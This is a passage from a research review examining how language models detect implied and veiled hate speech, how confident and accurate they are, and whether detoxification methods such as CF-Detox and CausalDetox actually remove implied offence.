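Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 points. With the fill-in-the-blank prompt, it flagged almost every tweet and had an F1 of 0.669. Flagging every tweet would have scored 0.667, so F1 alone would not have shown the over-flagging. Llama 2 also over-flagged, but less. GPT-3.5 was more balanced but missed 24% to 37% of the hateful tweets.

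Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. For example, the news headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", posted as a tweet, can cause a false alarm even though it only reports an attack and doesn't approve of it. Harmless texts in ToxiGen seldom combine a group with a sensitive topic. One text about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century names a group but no sensitive topic, and another about the relief of confiding in someone names no group. A model that simply flagged texts combining the two could therefore do well on ToxiGen. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms on that dataset with any of the five prompts and caught at least 92% of the hateful statements.

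This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing examples. Removing "black" from the headline and checking whether the verdict changed would test it more directly. It also doesn't explain why Mixtral, when given the A-or-B prompt, flagged every SBIC post but only 16% of ToxiGen's hateful statements, which are also about minorities. The answer format probably distorted Mixtral's verdicts too.

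The equal class sizes also make the models look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are hateful and GPT-3.5 performs as it did with the yes-or-no question. It would catch about 31 of them and flag about 187 harmless comments, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

### Does the model know when it is wrong?

False alarms would matter less if a model gave them low confidence, because a moderator could then review just the doubtful cases. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways:

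- Stated confidence: the model writes a percentage next to its answer.
- Agreement: the researchers ask several times with different prompts or examples and count how often the answers match.
- Token probability: they read off the probability that the model gave to the answer word, such as "Yes".

They then checked two properties. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into bands by confidence. AUC is here the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is no guide at all. These are the figures for GPT-3.5:

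| Measure | *Latent Hatred*: calibration error | AUC | ToxiGen: calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.054 | 0.580 | 0.144 | 0.788 |
| Agreement | 0.170 | 0.575 | 0.035 | 0.704 |
| Token probability | 0.151 | 0.667 | 0.045 | 0.959 |

Stated confidence has the smallest calibration error on the hard dataset, *Latent Hatred*, and the largest on the easy one, ToxiGen, because each confidence measure stayed in roughly the same range on both. Stated confidence was mostly between 70% and 80%, which happened to match GPT-3.5's accuracy of about 72% on *Latent Hatred*. The other two measures were mostly above 90%, which matched its accuracy on ToxiGen. A model that gave 75% confidence for every answer would also look well calibrated on *Latent Hatred*, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

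The prompts may have caused part of this. Their six examples gave confidence figures of 60%, 70%, 90%, 70%, 60% and 90%, which average 73%, and the models may have imitated them. Imitation can't explain the results for the other two measures. Token probability best separated right answers from wrong ones on every dataset, but its AUC on *Latent Hatred* never exceeded 0.67 in the main comparison.

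In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, was also extremely confident when judging political tweets while playing various political personas. In 89% of cases, it gave "offensive" a probability of at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. It also leaned strongly towards "offensive", even when the persona was supposed to play offensiveness down.

### Safety training and political personas

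Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output, which could plausibly make them too quick to see hate. Some users therefore prefer "uncensored" models, which have had little such training, hoping for a more neutral judge. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared the two kinds on implicit and explicit hate speech, with the models taking on political personas. The censored models were more accurate (69.0% "strict accuracy" versus 64.1%) and less influenced by the personas. All the models had serious trouble with irony and were overconfident, and their accuracy varied widely with the group a text targeted.

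The censored models' lead shrank from 14.6 points in the 2025 version of *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, where they scored 78.7%, to 4.9 points in the 2026 version. The 2025 version said that safety training itself made models resist personas. The 2026 version attributes the differences to "censorship-as-deployed" rather than to safety training in isolation. This is the safer reading, because two finished models can differ in much besides their safety training. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after it.

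Giving a model a persona seems to change which mistakes it makes more than how many. In an experiment described by the University of Queensland (2026), Gianluca Demartini and colleagues gave language models 400 personas with relatively extreme political positions. Precision and recall shifted with the persona's ideology, but overall accuracy did not. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), two large models, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, were more sensitive to hate against their persona's political side, whether left or right.

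Models can also differ this much without a persona. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared three models with about 7 billion parameters on tweets. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and flagged 3% of the inoffensive ones, while Mistral flagged 60% of the tweets that were not hate speech. None of the four kinds of prompt it tested, including step-by-step reasoning, worked for all three models. So a prompt that asks for more or less caution should be tested on the model that will use it.

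### Reliance on swearwords

In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted texts into four categories, hateful or harmless and with or without swearwords, and asked models only whether each text was hateful. The table gives accuracy on the two difficult categories of REACT, a multilingual dataset, averaged over five sets of texts about particular groups.

| Judge | Hateful without swearing: no examples | With examples | Harmless with swearing: no examples | With examples |
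|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 13% | – | 95% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 67% | 77% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64% | 85% | 88% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 80% | 77% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 79% | 83% | 75% |
| Agreement between annotators | 92% | – | 86% | – |

Labelled examples helped all five models catch hateful text that contained no swearing. But four of them also flagged more harmless swearing, so part of the gain came from flagging more text in general. Llama Guard 3, a model built for moderation, was no better here than the general-purpose models.

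Hate speech can be explicit without swearing. "There is no place for homosexuals in Namibia" contains no swear words but is openly hostile. If models miss sentences like this, they will probably miss more when the reader has to infer the hostility.

More encouragingly, every model in the table was right at least 95% of the time on harmless text without swearing. One such text, "Refugees from Ukraine talk about life under occupation", mentions a group alongside a sensitive topic, much like the Maryland headline. Models may therefore have become less likely to wrongly flag text on such topics since 2024, though the datasets differ too much to measure the change.

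Ye and colleagues also edited texts from HateCheck. When they masked the swearword in a hateful text, models more often labelled it harmless. Adding a swearword such as "Fuck." to the end of a harmless text made many models label it hateful, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Adding one to a hateful text had little effect on the language models. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking can change a text's meaning as well as its wording, so the results from adding swearwords are clearer evidence.

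Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. On REACT's hateful texts without swearing, it raised Llama's accuracy from 57% to 69% but lowered Gemma's from 77% to 53%. The prompt told models to check for profanity or offensive language before deciding about hate, which may have encouraged the shortcut the study was measuring.

### Hostility presented as an argument

The hardest recent test, *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026), uses texts that sound like reasonable arguments. A language model first extracted the hostile conclusion from an existing post, for example that a group should be expelled. The system then worked backwards to a general belief ("Groups that increase crime harm the community") and a claim about the group (that it increases crime "in our town"). The resulting text contains only these two statements and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. A second version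 replaces the group's name with a coded term, and a third hides the hostility behind disclaimers and insinuation.

The table shows the percentage of texts each model flagged as hateful. The last row gives the percentage of a sample that most annotators accepted as conveying a hostile view.

| Judge | Original posts | Argument | Coded group | Veiled hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
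| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Annotators | – | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

The last row shows that annotators found a hostile view in only 64% of the veiled texts, so GPT-5-mini's 49.8% is less of a failure than it appears. ShieldGemma, which is a moderation model, and GPT-OSS-20B still fall far short of the annotators' rate. The generation process also discarded texts that a safety filter rejected, which makes the benchmark harder for similar filters. Su and colleagues state as a limitation that the test has no harmless texts, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%.

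False alarms are a concern with GPT-5-mini. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used it to label about 7,800 machine-written texts that people had already labelled. It called 748 harmless texts hateful, about 18% of them, and 270 hateful texts harmless, about 7%. These texts weren't chosen for being implicit. The model can therefore flag ordinary text about groups and also miss a carefully worded hateful argument, and no single change to its threshold would correct both errors.

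Su and colleagues also gave three models the missing step in the reasoning, for example that the group "harm our community". Qwen3 4B's detection rate on the veiled texts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. The first claim is well supported. But the added sentence is openly hostile, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could find it unaided, or that it would refrain from adding a similar one to a harmless text.

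Published tests lag behind the models in use. In the studies of implied or veiled hate described here, the newest models are GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, and many of the others are small open models from 2024 and 2025. Yue and Vance tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but on general toxicity in news comments. A Delft University of Technology student thesis, *Which definition of hate speech does the default behaviour of large language models align with most closely?* (2026), is unusual in including Gemma 4. The strongest current models may do much better than these figures suggest, but nobody has yet published results showing that.

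### Asking for the inference before the verdict

A pragmatic inference prompt asks the model to work out the hidden claim before it judges the text. The general sequence is to state the literal meaning, identify what the writer takes for granted, write out the implied claim, and only then give a verdict. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference Chain (PIC) Improving LLMs' Reasoning of Authentic Implicit Toxic Language*, based their version on relevance theory and tested it on Chinese comments about gender. The model receives a comment with the post it answers, and has to:

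1. Explain any metaphors or words with a special meaning.
2. Explain the literal meaning in plain language.
3. Identify anything in the meaning that conflicts with gender equality, or answer "None".
4. Decide whether the comment discriminates by gender.
5. Choose a label: non-toxic, toxic towards women, toxic towards men, or anti-toxic.

Suppose an airline announces that its new captain, Anna Berg, will fly her first route tomorrow, and someone replies, "I hope someone has shown her where the kitchen is." In this invented example, the steps might produce:

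1. "Kitchen" can stand for housework, which a stereotype assigns to women.
2. The writer hopes that a colleague has told the captain where the kitchen is.
3. A captain's job is to fly the aircraft. The reply assumes that a woman belongs in the kitchen, and so implies that she shouldn't be flying.
4. This is discrimination against women.
5. The label is "toxic towards women".

One of Chen and Wang's real examples contains a pun on the Chinese words for "man" and a cut of meat. GPT-4o explained the pun and identified the implied claim that men exist only to entertain others when it used the five steps. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it made only vague connections to sarcasm and chose the wrong label.

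The dataset has 3,097 comments, of which 2,148 are non-toxic. The table gives accuracy, and the last row shows the result of always answering "non-toxic".

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 64.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.5% | 47.0% | 51.6% | 61.8% | 54.3% |
| Safety rules | 72.2% | 61.7% | 52.1% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
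| Five inference steps | 76.2% | 68.8% | 64.9% | 74.4% | 55.9% |
| Inference steps and rules | 77.2% | 69.2% | 67.0% | 78.8% | 56.4% |
| Always "non-toxic" | 69.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% |

The inference steps raised accuracy by 12 to 20 points for every model except QwQ, but only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then scored above the last row. Adding three worked examples to the steps helped DeepSeek-V2.5 but lowered Llama's accuracy from 68.8% to 53.8%. Chen and Wang suggest that QwQ, the only model in the test built for reasoning, may have become better at logic but worse at pragmatic inference. One model is weak evidence for that, and another reasoning model, o3, did best in Arai and Ren's test of implied meanings.

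It is also uncertain which part of the prompt helps. Unlike the label-only prompt, the third step names the principle that a toxic comment violates, so part of the gain may come from this definition rather than from inference. Researchers could test this by adding only the definition to the label-only prompt, or by removing one step at a time from the final prompt.

Chen and Wang tested an earlier, six-step version by adding its steps one by one. They dropped the first two steps because these lowered accuracy. But all 400 comments in that test were toxic, so a step that made the model flag everything would have looked like an improvement. The 400 comments are also part of the full dataset, so the researchers chose the steps partly using their test data.

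### Will the model invent a hidden meaning?

A model that must look for a hidden insult may find one that isn't there. If the post had said, "Anna starts in our accounts office tomorrow," the reply about the kitchen would be harmless, because new staff need to know where the coffee is. A model that follows the five steps could still mention the stereotype in step 1 and base an accusation on it in step 3.

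Chen and Wang's results rule out the worst case, in which a model finds an insult in every comment. More than two-thirds of their comments were non-toxic, so such a model would have been right at most 28% of the time. But the results still allow for many false alarms. GPT-4o made about 737 mistakes with the five steps, and if all of them were on non-toxic comments, it would have flagged 34% of those comments. The true figure is lower if it missed any toxic comments, but it could still be too high for moderation.

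False alarms were also common without the steps. DeepSeek-V2.5 made about 1,704 mistakes when asked only for a label. At most 949 of these could have been on comments from other categories, so it must have mislabelled at least 755 non-toxic comments, or 35% of them. The steps may have prevented some of these false alarms, because the model has to explain the literal meaning first and step 3 explicitly offers "None" as an option.

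Other evidence is mixed. On the Persian tweets in *ParsHate*, implicit hate made up 22% of the hateful tweets that GPT-5 missed, compared with 31% for the trained Llama 3 model. Bokaei and colleagues take this as a partial improvement in detecting implicit hate, but add that GPT-5 too often flagged neutral metaphors as hateful. The objection predicts this mistake, and GPT-5 made it without a prompt like Chen and Wang's. In Ye and colleagues' test on REACT, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning changed average accuracy on harmless text without swearing by no more than three points for any model, but their prompt asked about profanity and hate, not hidden meaning.

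A system can probably reduce the risk by using long chains of inference only for texts that need them. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026), a lighter form of inference worked better on directly toxic language and a heavier one on indirect social bias. The task was to correct text, so the finding may not carry over to detection.

A prompt could also ask for the writer's attitude. *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (2026) argues for separating what a text expresses or implies from the attitudes of the people involved towards it. For the Maryland headline, a model would record that someone attacked black women's home and that the writer is reporting the attack rather than endorsing it. In the kitchen example, the model would need evidence that the writer holds the stereotype. The post about the pilot provides that evidence, but the post about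 the accounts office doesn't. The paper demonstrates its scheme by mapping the labels of existing datasets onto it, which doesn't show whether a model that follows the scheme would raise fewer false alarms.

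## Do detoxification methods remove implied offence?

Detoxification means rewriting a text to make it less toxic, or changing a language model so that it writes less toxic text. Rewriting has to keep the harmless part of the text's meaning. Changing a model affects everything it writes, including harmless text about the groups that people insult. Both approaches lower toxicity classifiers' scores, but it is much less certain that they remove implied offence, because researchers have mostly measured the results with classifiers that often miss it.

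### Rewriting a text until its label changes

The word edits that explain a classifier's decision can also produce a new text. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, present a method called CF-Detox:

1. Train a toxicity classifier and select the texts that it labels toxic.
2. Estimate how much each word contributed to the label, for example by hiding different combinations of words.
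3. Mask the most important words and let a masked language model suggest replacements.
4. Continue until the classifier labels the text non-toxic, favouring versions close in meaning to the original.
5. Work out which replacements changed the label, then search again with a focus on those words, to avoid unnecessary edits.

In one of their examples, the first search replaces a swearword with "hell" and also changes "you" to "they". The last step is meant to prevent the second change, which wasn't needed.

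The search prefers versions with a high value of p − 0.3 × d. Here p is the classifier's probability that the version is non-toxic, and d is its distance in meaning from the original, from 0 to 1. This invented example, with invented scores, shows how an insult can survive:

| Version | p | d | p − 0.3 × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Another brilliant plan from that idiot. It only cost us the house." | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
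| "Another brilliant plan from that genius. It only cost us the house." | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.935 |
| "His plan failed and cost us the house." | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.905 |

The classifier misses the sarcasm and gives both rewrites the same probability, so CF-Detox picks the one closer to the original. This edit turns an open insult into an implied one. If the original text had been the "genius" version, the classifier would have labelled it harmless and CF-Detox would have left it unchanged.

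Bhan and colleagues compared CF-Detox with three earlier methods. CondBERT replaces words that a simple word-based classifier selects. MaRCo finds words to replace by comparing a model trained on toxic text with one trained on harmless text. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole text. Each cell gives the percentage of rewrites that a separate classifier labelled non-toxic, then their similarity in meaning to the originals.

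| Source of the texts | CF-Detox | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blog about microaggressions | 95.1 / 84.6 | 98.1 / 66.2 | 91.6 / 78.4 | 82.1 / 65.2 |
| SBIC, hateful posts | 87.6 / 90.2 | 95.9 / 75.6 | 91.7 / 75.6 | 70.2 / 74.7 |
| DynaHate | 82.9 / 86.4 | 92.3 / 68.8 | 89.9 / 71.2 | 70.2 / 68.4 |

CF-Detox preserved the most meaning, while CondBERT removed the most measured toxicity. The microaggressions blog is the most relevant source for implied offence, because microaggressions often contain no offensive word. Three of the four methods did best on it, but the results don't include scores for the original texts. If the grading classifier would have rated many of those texts non-toxic before any rewriting, a high percentage is weak evidence that the rewriting removed offence.

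Bhan and colleagues warn that an unreliable classifier can wrongly label a rewritten text as harmless, and that a dishonest user could use such a tool to disguise a toxic text. Hiding an insult from the classifier changes the label just as well as removing it, so the search cannot distinguish between the two.

### Training a model with word scores

Madhavan and colleagues used CFL to detoxify two small models, GPT-2 and OPT. They gave the models toxic prompts and collected about 25 continuations of each prompt. They scored the toxicity of every continuation using the table of average treatment effects (ATEs), then fine-tuned the model to lower these scores. Between these updates, they trained the model to predict harmless text so that it would stay fluent.

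They tested the result on RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, with Perspective API as the judge. The model again wrote 25 continuations per prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The other measure is the chance that at least one of the 25 scores above 0.5. These are the results for the version of CFL that scores a sentence by its highest ATE:

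| Model and measure | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, expected maximum toxicity | 0.336 → 0.268 | 0.755 → 0.729 |
| OPT, at least one toxic continuation | 0.237 → 0.120 | 0.966 → 0.966 |
| GPT-2, expected maximum toxicity | 0.313 → 0.263 | 0.770 → 0.732 |
| GPT-2, at least one toxic continuation | 0.179 → 0.111 | 0.978 → 0.967 |

On harmless prompts, OPT became half as likely to produce a toxic continuation, but on toxic prompts the chance didn't change. The result for toxic prompts may understate the effect, because these scores seem to cover the prompt and the continuation together, and a toxic prompt can push the score above 0.5 by itself. Madhavan and colleagues also give scores that seem to cover the continuation alone, in which OPT's chance of producing a toxic continuation fell from 0.770 to 0.717 on toxic prompts and from 0.327 to 0.199 on harmless ones.

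None of these figures separates open from implied offence, but there is little reason to expect the training method to reduce implied offence, because it penalises words with high ATEs. A sentence such as "They are not human" may contain no such words.

### Adjusting attention heads

CausalDetox, the method of Wang and colleagues, adjusts the attention heads that contribute most to toxic output. It ranks them by their probability of necessity and sufficiency:

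PNS = P(toxic if the signal is present, and not toxic if it is absent)

An exact calculation would require both outcomes for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. The procedure is as follows:

1. Another language model, Vicuna-13B, writes a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence in a dataset.
2. The model under study reads the paraphrases while the researchers record the output of every head. Models of this size typically have about 1,000 heads.
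3. A statistical model estimates each head's PNS, allowing for influences that the heads share, such as topic and style.
4. For the highest-ranked heads (36 of them in Llama 3 8B), the researchers calculate the average difference between a head's output on non-toxic and on toxic paraphrases.
5. While the model writes, they add a multiple of this difference to each selected head's output, which moves it in the non-toxic direction.

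They tested this on prompts derived from *Latent Hatred*, among others. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' text, as scored by the Detoxify classifier. The middle column gives results for an earlier method that selects heads by how accurately their outputs predict toxicity.

| Model | Unchanged | Heads chosen by accuracy | CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
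| Vicuna 7B | 0.228 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.236 | 0.217 | 0.194 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.283 | 0.167 | 0.145 |

The reductions range from 18% for Mistral to 49% for Qwen. They don't depend heavily on implicit examples, since adjustments calculated from ToxiGen lowered Llama's score on these prompts to 0.216, almost as low as with implicit examples.

However, these prompts come from Vicuna, which was instructed to write a toxic version of each tweet and may have added open insults that the original lacked. Detoxify may also miss implied offence in the continuations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers can overlook subtle toxicity that depends on context, and that implicit bias might persist after their intervention.

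One of their sample outputs is more encouraging. Given an opening about why illegal immigrants come to a country, the unchanged model wrote that they steal jobs and commit crimes, while the adjusted model wrote that they seek better opportunities. Neither continuation contains a slur, so here the method did more than replace an offensive word; it changed a stereotype. But the example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

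Attention heads also account for only part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 36 highest-ranked heads in Llama, average toxicity on ToxiGen fell only from 0.250 to 0.209. Stronger adjustments lowered toxicity further but made the text less fluent. With 72 heads and twice the usual strength, toxicity on the *Latent Hatred* prompts fell to 0.099, but fluency dropped to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2. Much of that text must have been harmless only because it was close to gibberish.

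### Inferring what is wrong before correcting it

A model could also work out why a reply is offensive and then correct it. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* gives the example "let's donate a boat for them to go home", said about immigrants. The sentence contains no offensive word to replace, so the model has to infer the hostility.

The paper tests two kinds of inference. The light kind asks whether the reply contains explicit problems, such as insults or threats, and how to remove them. The heavy kind has five steps:

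1. Identify the actions that the reply mentions or implies.
2. Work out their consequences.
3. Connect the consequences to moral values such as care, fairness and liberty.
4. Explain whether the reply respects or violates those values.
5. Revise the actions responsible for any violation.

The researchers had another language model write these inferences for thousands of examples, then trained small Llama models on them. One test used Perspective API to measure how toxic openly toxic replies remained after correction. The other used questions about gender, nationality and disability, where a biased reply relies on a stereotype. If someone asks "Who is good at math?" and the context doesn't give the answer, the reply "It is Thomas" is biased, and the correct reply is that there isn't enough information. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three subjects.

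| Training | Remaining toxicity, 1B model | Remaining toxicity, 3B model | Bias test, 1B model | Bias test, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.429 | 0.491 | 40–49% | 77–85% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 0.056 | 0.039 | 38–45% | 45–47% |
| Light inference | 0.038 | 0.037 | 85–89% | 77–89% |
| Heavy inference | 0.057 | 0.045 | 91–94% | 91–95% |

Light inference worked best on open toxicity, and heavy inference worked best on indirect bias. The column labels in the latest version of the paper are probably wrong. They put the higher bias scores under light inference, but the text still says heavy inference worked better on bias, as does an earlier version.

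The light version of inference was trained on RealToxicityPrompts, which also supplied the toxicity test, while the heavy version was trained on a collection of moral judgements. Some of the light version's advantage on toxicity may therefore come from training on data similar to the test data.

The bias test is closer to implied offence, because a reply can be biased without containing an offensive word. Half of the replies were already unbiased, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. Heavy inference did far better, but a model could also do well by learning to say there isn't enough information, without inferring what a stereotype implies. The paper acknowledges that its toxicity test covers only explicit language, so it has no result for remarks like the one about the boat.

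### When the guide and the judge share a blind spot

An evaluation is circular if the classifier that guides a detoxification method also scores the results. The light inference test is nearly circular. Its training examples were toxic replies paired with rewrites that Perspective API had scored below 0.1, and Perspective then scored the trained model's output. If Perspective misses the toxicity in a sarcastic rewrite, that rewrite enters the training data as a good example, and similar sarcasm from the trained model later counts as success.

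Madhavan and colleagues used one set of classifiers to calculate ATEs and Perspective to grade the results, and Bhan and colleagues also used separate classifiers. Using separate classifiers prevents a method from scoring well just by exploiting one classifier's peculiarities, but it doesn't help with remarks that both classifiers miss.

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are openly toxic and another 5% are toxic only by implication. A classifier catches 90% of the open cases and 20% of the implied ones, and raises no false alarms. Method A turns half of the open cases into implied ones and removes the other half. Method B removes every implied case and leaves the open ones.

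| | Openly toxic | Toxic by implication | True toxicity | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 5% | 15% | 9% + 1% = 10% |
| After method A | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% + 2% = 2% |
| After method B | 10% | 0% | 10% | 9% + 0% = 9% |

Both methods reduce true toxicity by a third, but by the classifier's scores, A reduces it by 80% and B by only 10%. A developer who relied on these scores would choose A, although it doubles the amount of implied offence.

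The classifier's recall alone isn't enough to correct the measured rate, because it differs for open and implied toxicity. A measured rate of 2% could mean that 2.2% of the outputs are toxic, if all the toxic ones are openly toxic, or 10%, if they are all toxic by implication. Someone has to read the outputs to find out which figure is closer. None of these studies measured how often detoxification turns open insults into implied ones, so this example can't show how misleading the published scores are.

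### What people find in the output

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared automatic scores with human ratings. They worked with a model of 1.4 billion parameters and combined three methods:

- removing training documents that Perspective API scored above a limit
- generating up to four continuations and returning the first one that a second classifier considered almost certainly harmless
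- steering the model's internal signals away from toxicity as it wrote

With all three methods at their strongest, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.44 to 0.01 for harmless prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 for toxic ones.

Annotators then rated 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three people rating each text. Their average ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so detoxification did make the output less offensive to people. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as likely to be toxic were false alarms. The DeepMind researchers (2021) reported that, for texts scoring above 0.75, the average human rating fell almost to zero while Perspective's average score stayed around 0.85. With the strictest filter on the training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5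 contained the word "gay".

These are false alarms, whereas implied offence leads to misses. Welbl and colleagues gave annotators extra texts with high scores, which helps in studying false alarms but not in finding offence that Perspective missed. Both errors could affect the same model. The few outputs that a classifier still flags might be mostly harmless, while most of the remaining offence goes unflagged. Lowering the score further would then do little to reduce the offence that readers see.

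The false alarms also harm the groups concerned. Welbl and colleagues measured loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for sentences about women. The loss also rose more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans. It rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

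*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also tested several detoxification techniques on tweets. All of them made the models much worse at predicting toxic tweets, as intended, but also somewhat worse at predicting harmless ones. The decline on harmless tweets was probably partly because the techniques were trained on online comments instead of tweets. CFL appears to do less of this damage. In Madhavan and colleagues' comparison, its loss on sentences about particular groups rose less than that of Welbl and colleagues' models.

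Filtering can also make a model less useful for detecting toxicity. Welbl and colleagues trained a simple toxicity classifier on the model's internal signals, and its F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when the model was trained only on the most strictly filtered data. A model trained on little toxic text may recognise less of it, though Welbl and colleagues didn't test implied offence separately.

Human ratings can also correct a misleading comparison between groups. When the prompts were tweets, the filtered model still produced toxic text more often after African-American English (probability 0.22) than after white-aligned English (0.14), according to Perspective's scores. Annotators' average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

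Newer studies have also included human judgements, but on a smaller scale or with a narrower question. Bhan and colleagues asked five annotators to rank the four rewriting methods on 20 texts from each dataset. CondBERT's rewrites were ranked least toxic on two of the three datasets, largely in line with the classifier's results. Because the annotators only ranked the rewrites, their judgements don't show whether the best ones were still insulting.

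Three annotators compared 300 pairs of corrected replies without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the light inference method to ordinary step-by-step reasoning 64% of the time. Perspective's scores for the two methods differed by only 0.002 to 0.018, so people can see clear differences between texts that a classifier rates almost equally harmless. But all the original replies were openly toxic, and the annotators only chose the better correction in each pair.

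Wang and colleagues came closest to testing implied offence, because they told annotators to count mild or implicit toxicity. Two of the researchers rated Llama's outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184 with CausalDetox, or about three fewer toxic outputs, but the two raters disagreed on about eight in 60. The drop could reflect a real improvement, but it could easily be due to chance, and the ratings don't separate implied offence from open insults.

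A larger study could settle the question if annotators saw the prompts and labelled open and implied offence separately. If 5% of outputs contained implied offence, a sample of 60 would include only about three such outputs. Researchers would need about 900 outputs from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% at the 5% significance level.

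## Do the labels and tests measure implied offence?

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. A classifier might do well on a benchmark for implicit hate because it recognises implied offence, or because the hateful posts in that benchmark tend to mention certain topics, and its score would be the same either way. The score also depends on whether the annotators who labelled the posts understood them.

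### From a definition to a score

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) follows the social sciences in describing measurement as two steps. Researchers first turn a broad concept, such as toxicity, into a construct, an explicit definition of what they want to measure. They then build an instrument to measure it. For a toxicity classifier, the instrument includes the instructions to annotators, the training texts, the model and the threshold.

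Perspective API publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to annotators treated either condition as enough. An annotator could therefore label a crude joke between friends as toxic even though nobody would leave because of it.

The part about leaving is doubtful as a general rule. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds, so toxicity apparently keeps some readers engaged. The effect of toxicity depends on the reader, especially when the offence is implied, because a coded insult can't drive away someone who doesn't know the code.

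Testing a classifier on a benchmark may not expose such problems. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 evaluated Perspective against a benchmark's labels. The toxicity labels usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. In those cases, a high score shows that Perspective learned the scheme, which could still be a poor measure of toxicity.

### When annotators disagree

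Annotators have more room to disagree when the offence is implied. In *ParsHate*, agreement on which words to mark was 0.44 for implicit spans and 0.64 for explicit ones. Two people can both find a tweet hateful but mark different parts of it, so they may disagree less about whether a tweet is hateful than these figures suggest.

Annotators' own views also affect the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) reported that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate African-American English as toxic. Perspective also flags African-American English too often, but Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, outsiders can't tell whether the fault lies with the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw.

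Many researchers treat disagreements between annotators as noise and settle them by majority vote. Some disagreement is noise, such as the annotators' mistakes that Anuchitanukul and colleagues found. But Hartmann and colleagues regard disagreement about a contested construct as information. They want a classifier's score to reflect how far people agree, and datasets to record how judgements vary with the annotator's identity and the group under attack.

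Which view is right depends on why people disagree. The table shows the chance that a majority of annotators will recognise an offensive post if they vote independently.

| Share of people who recognise the offence | Three annotators | Eleven annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% |

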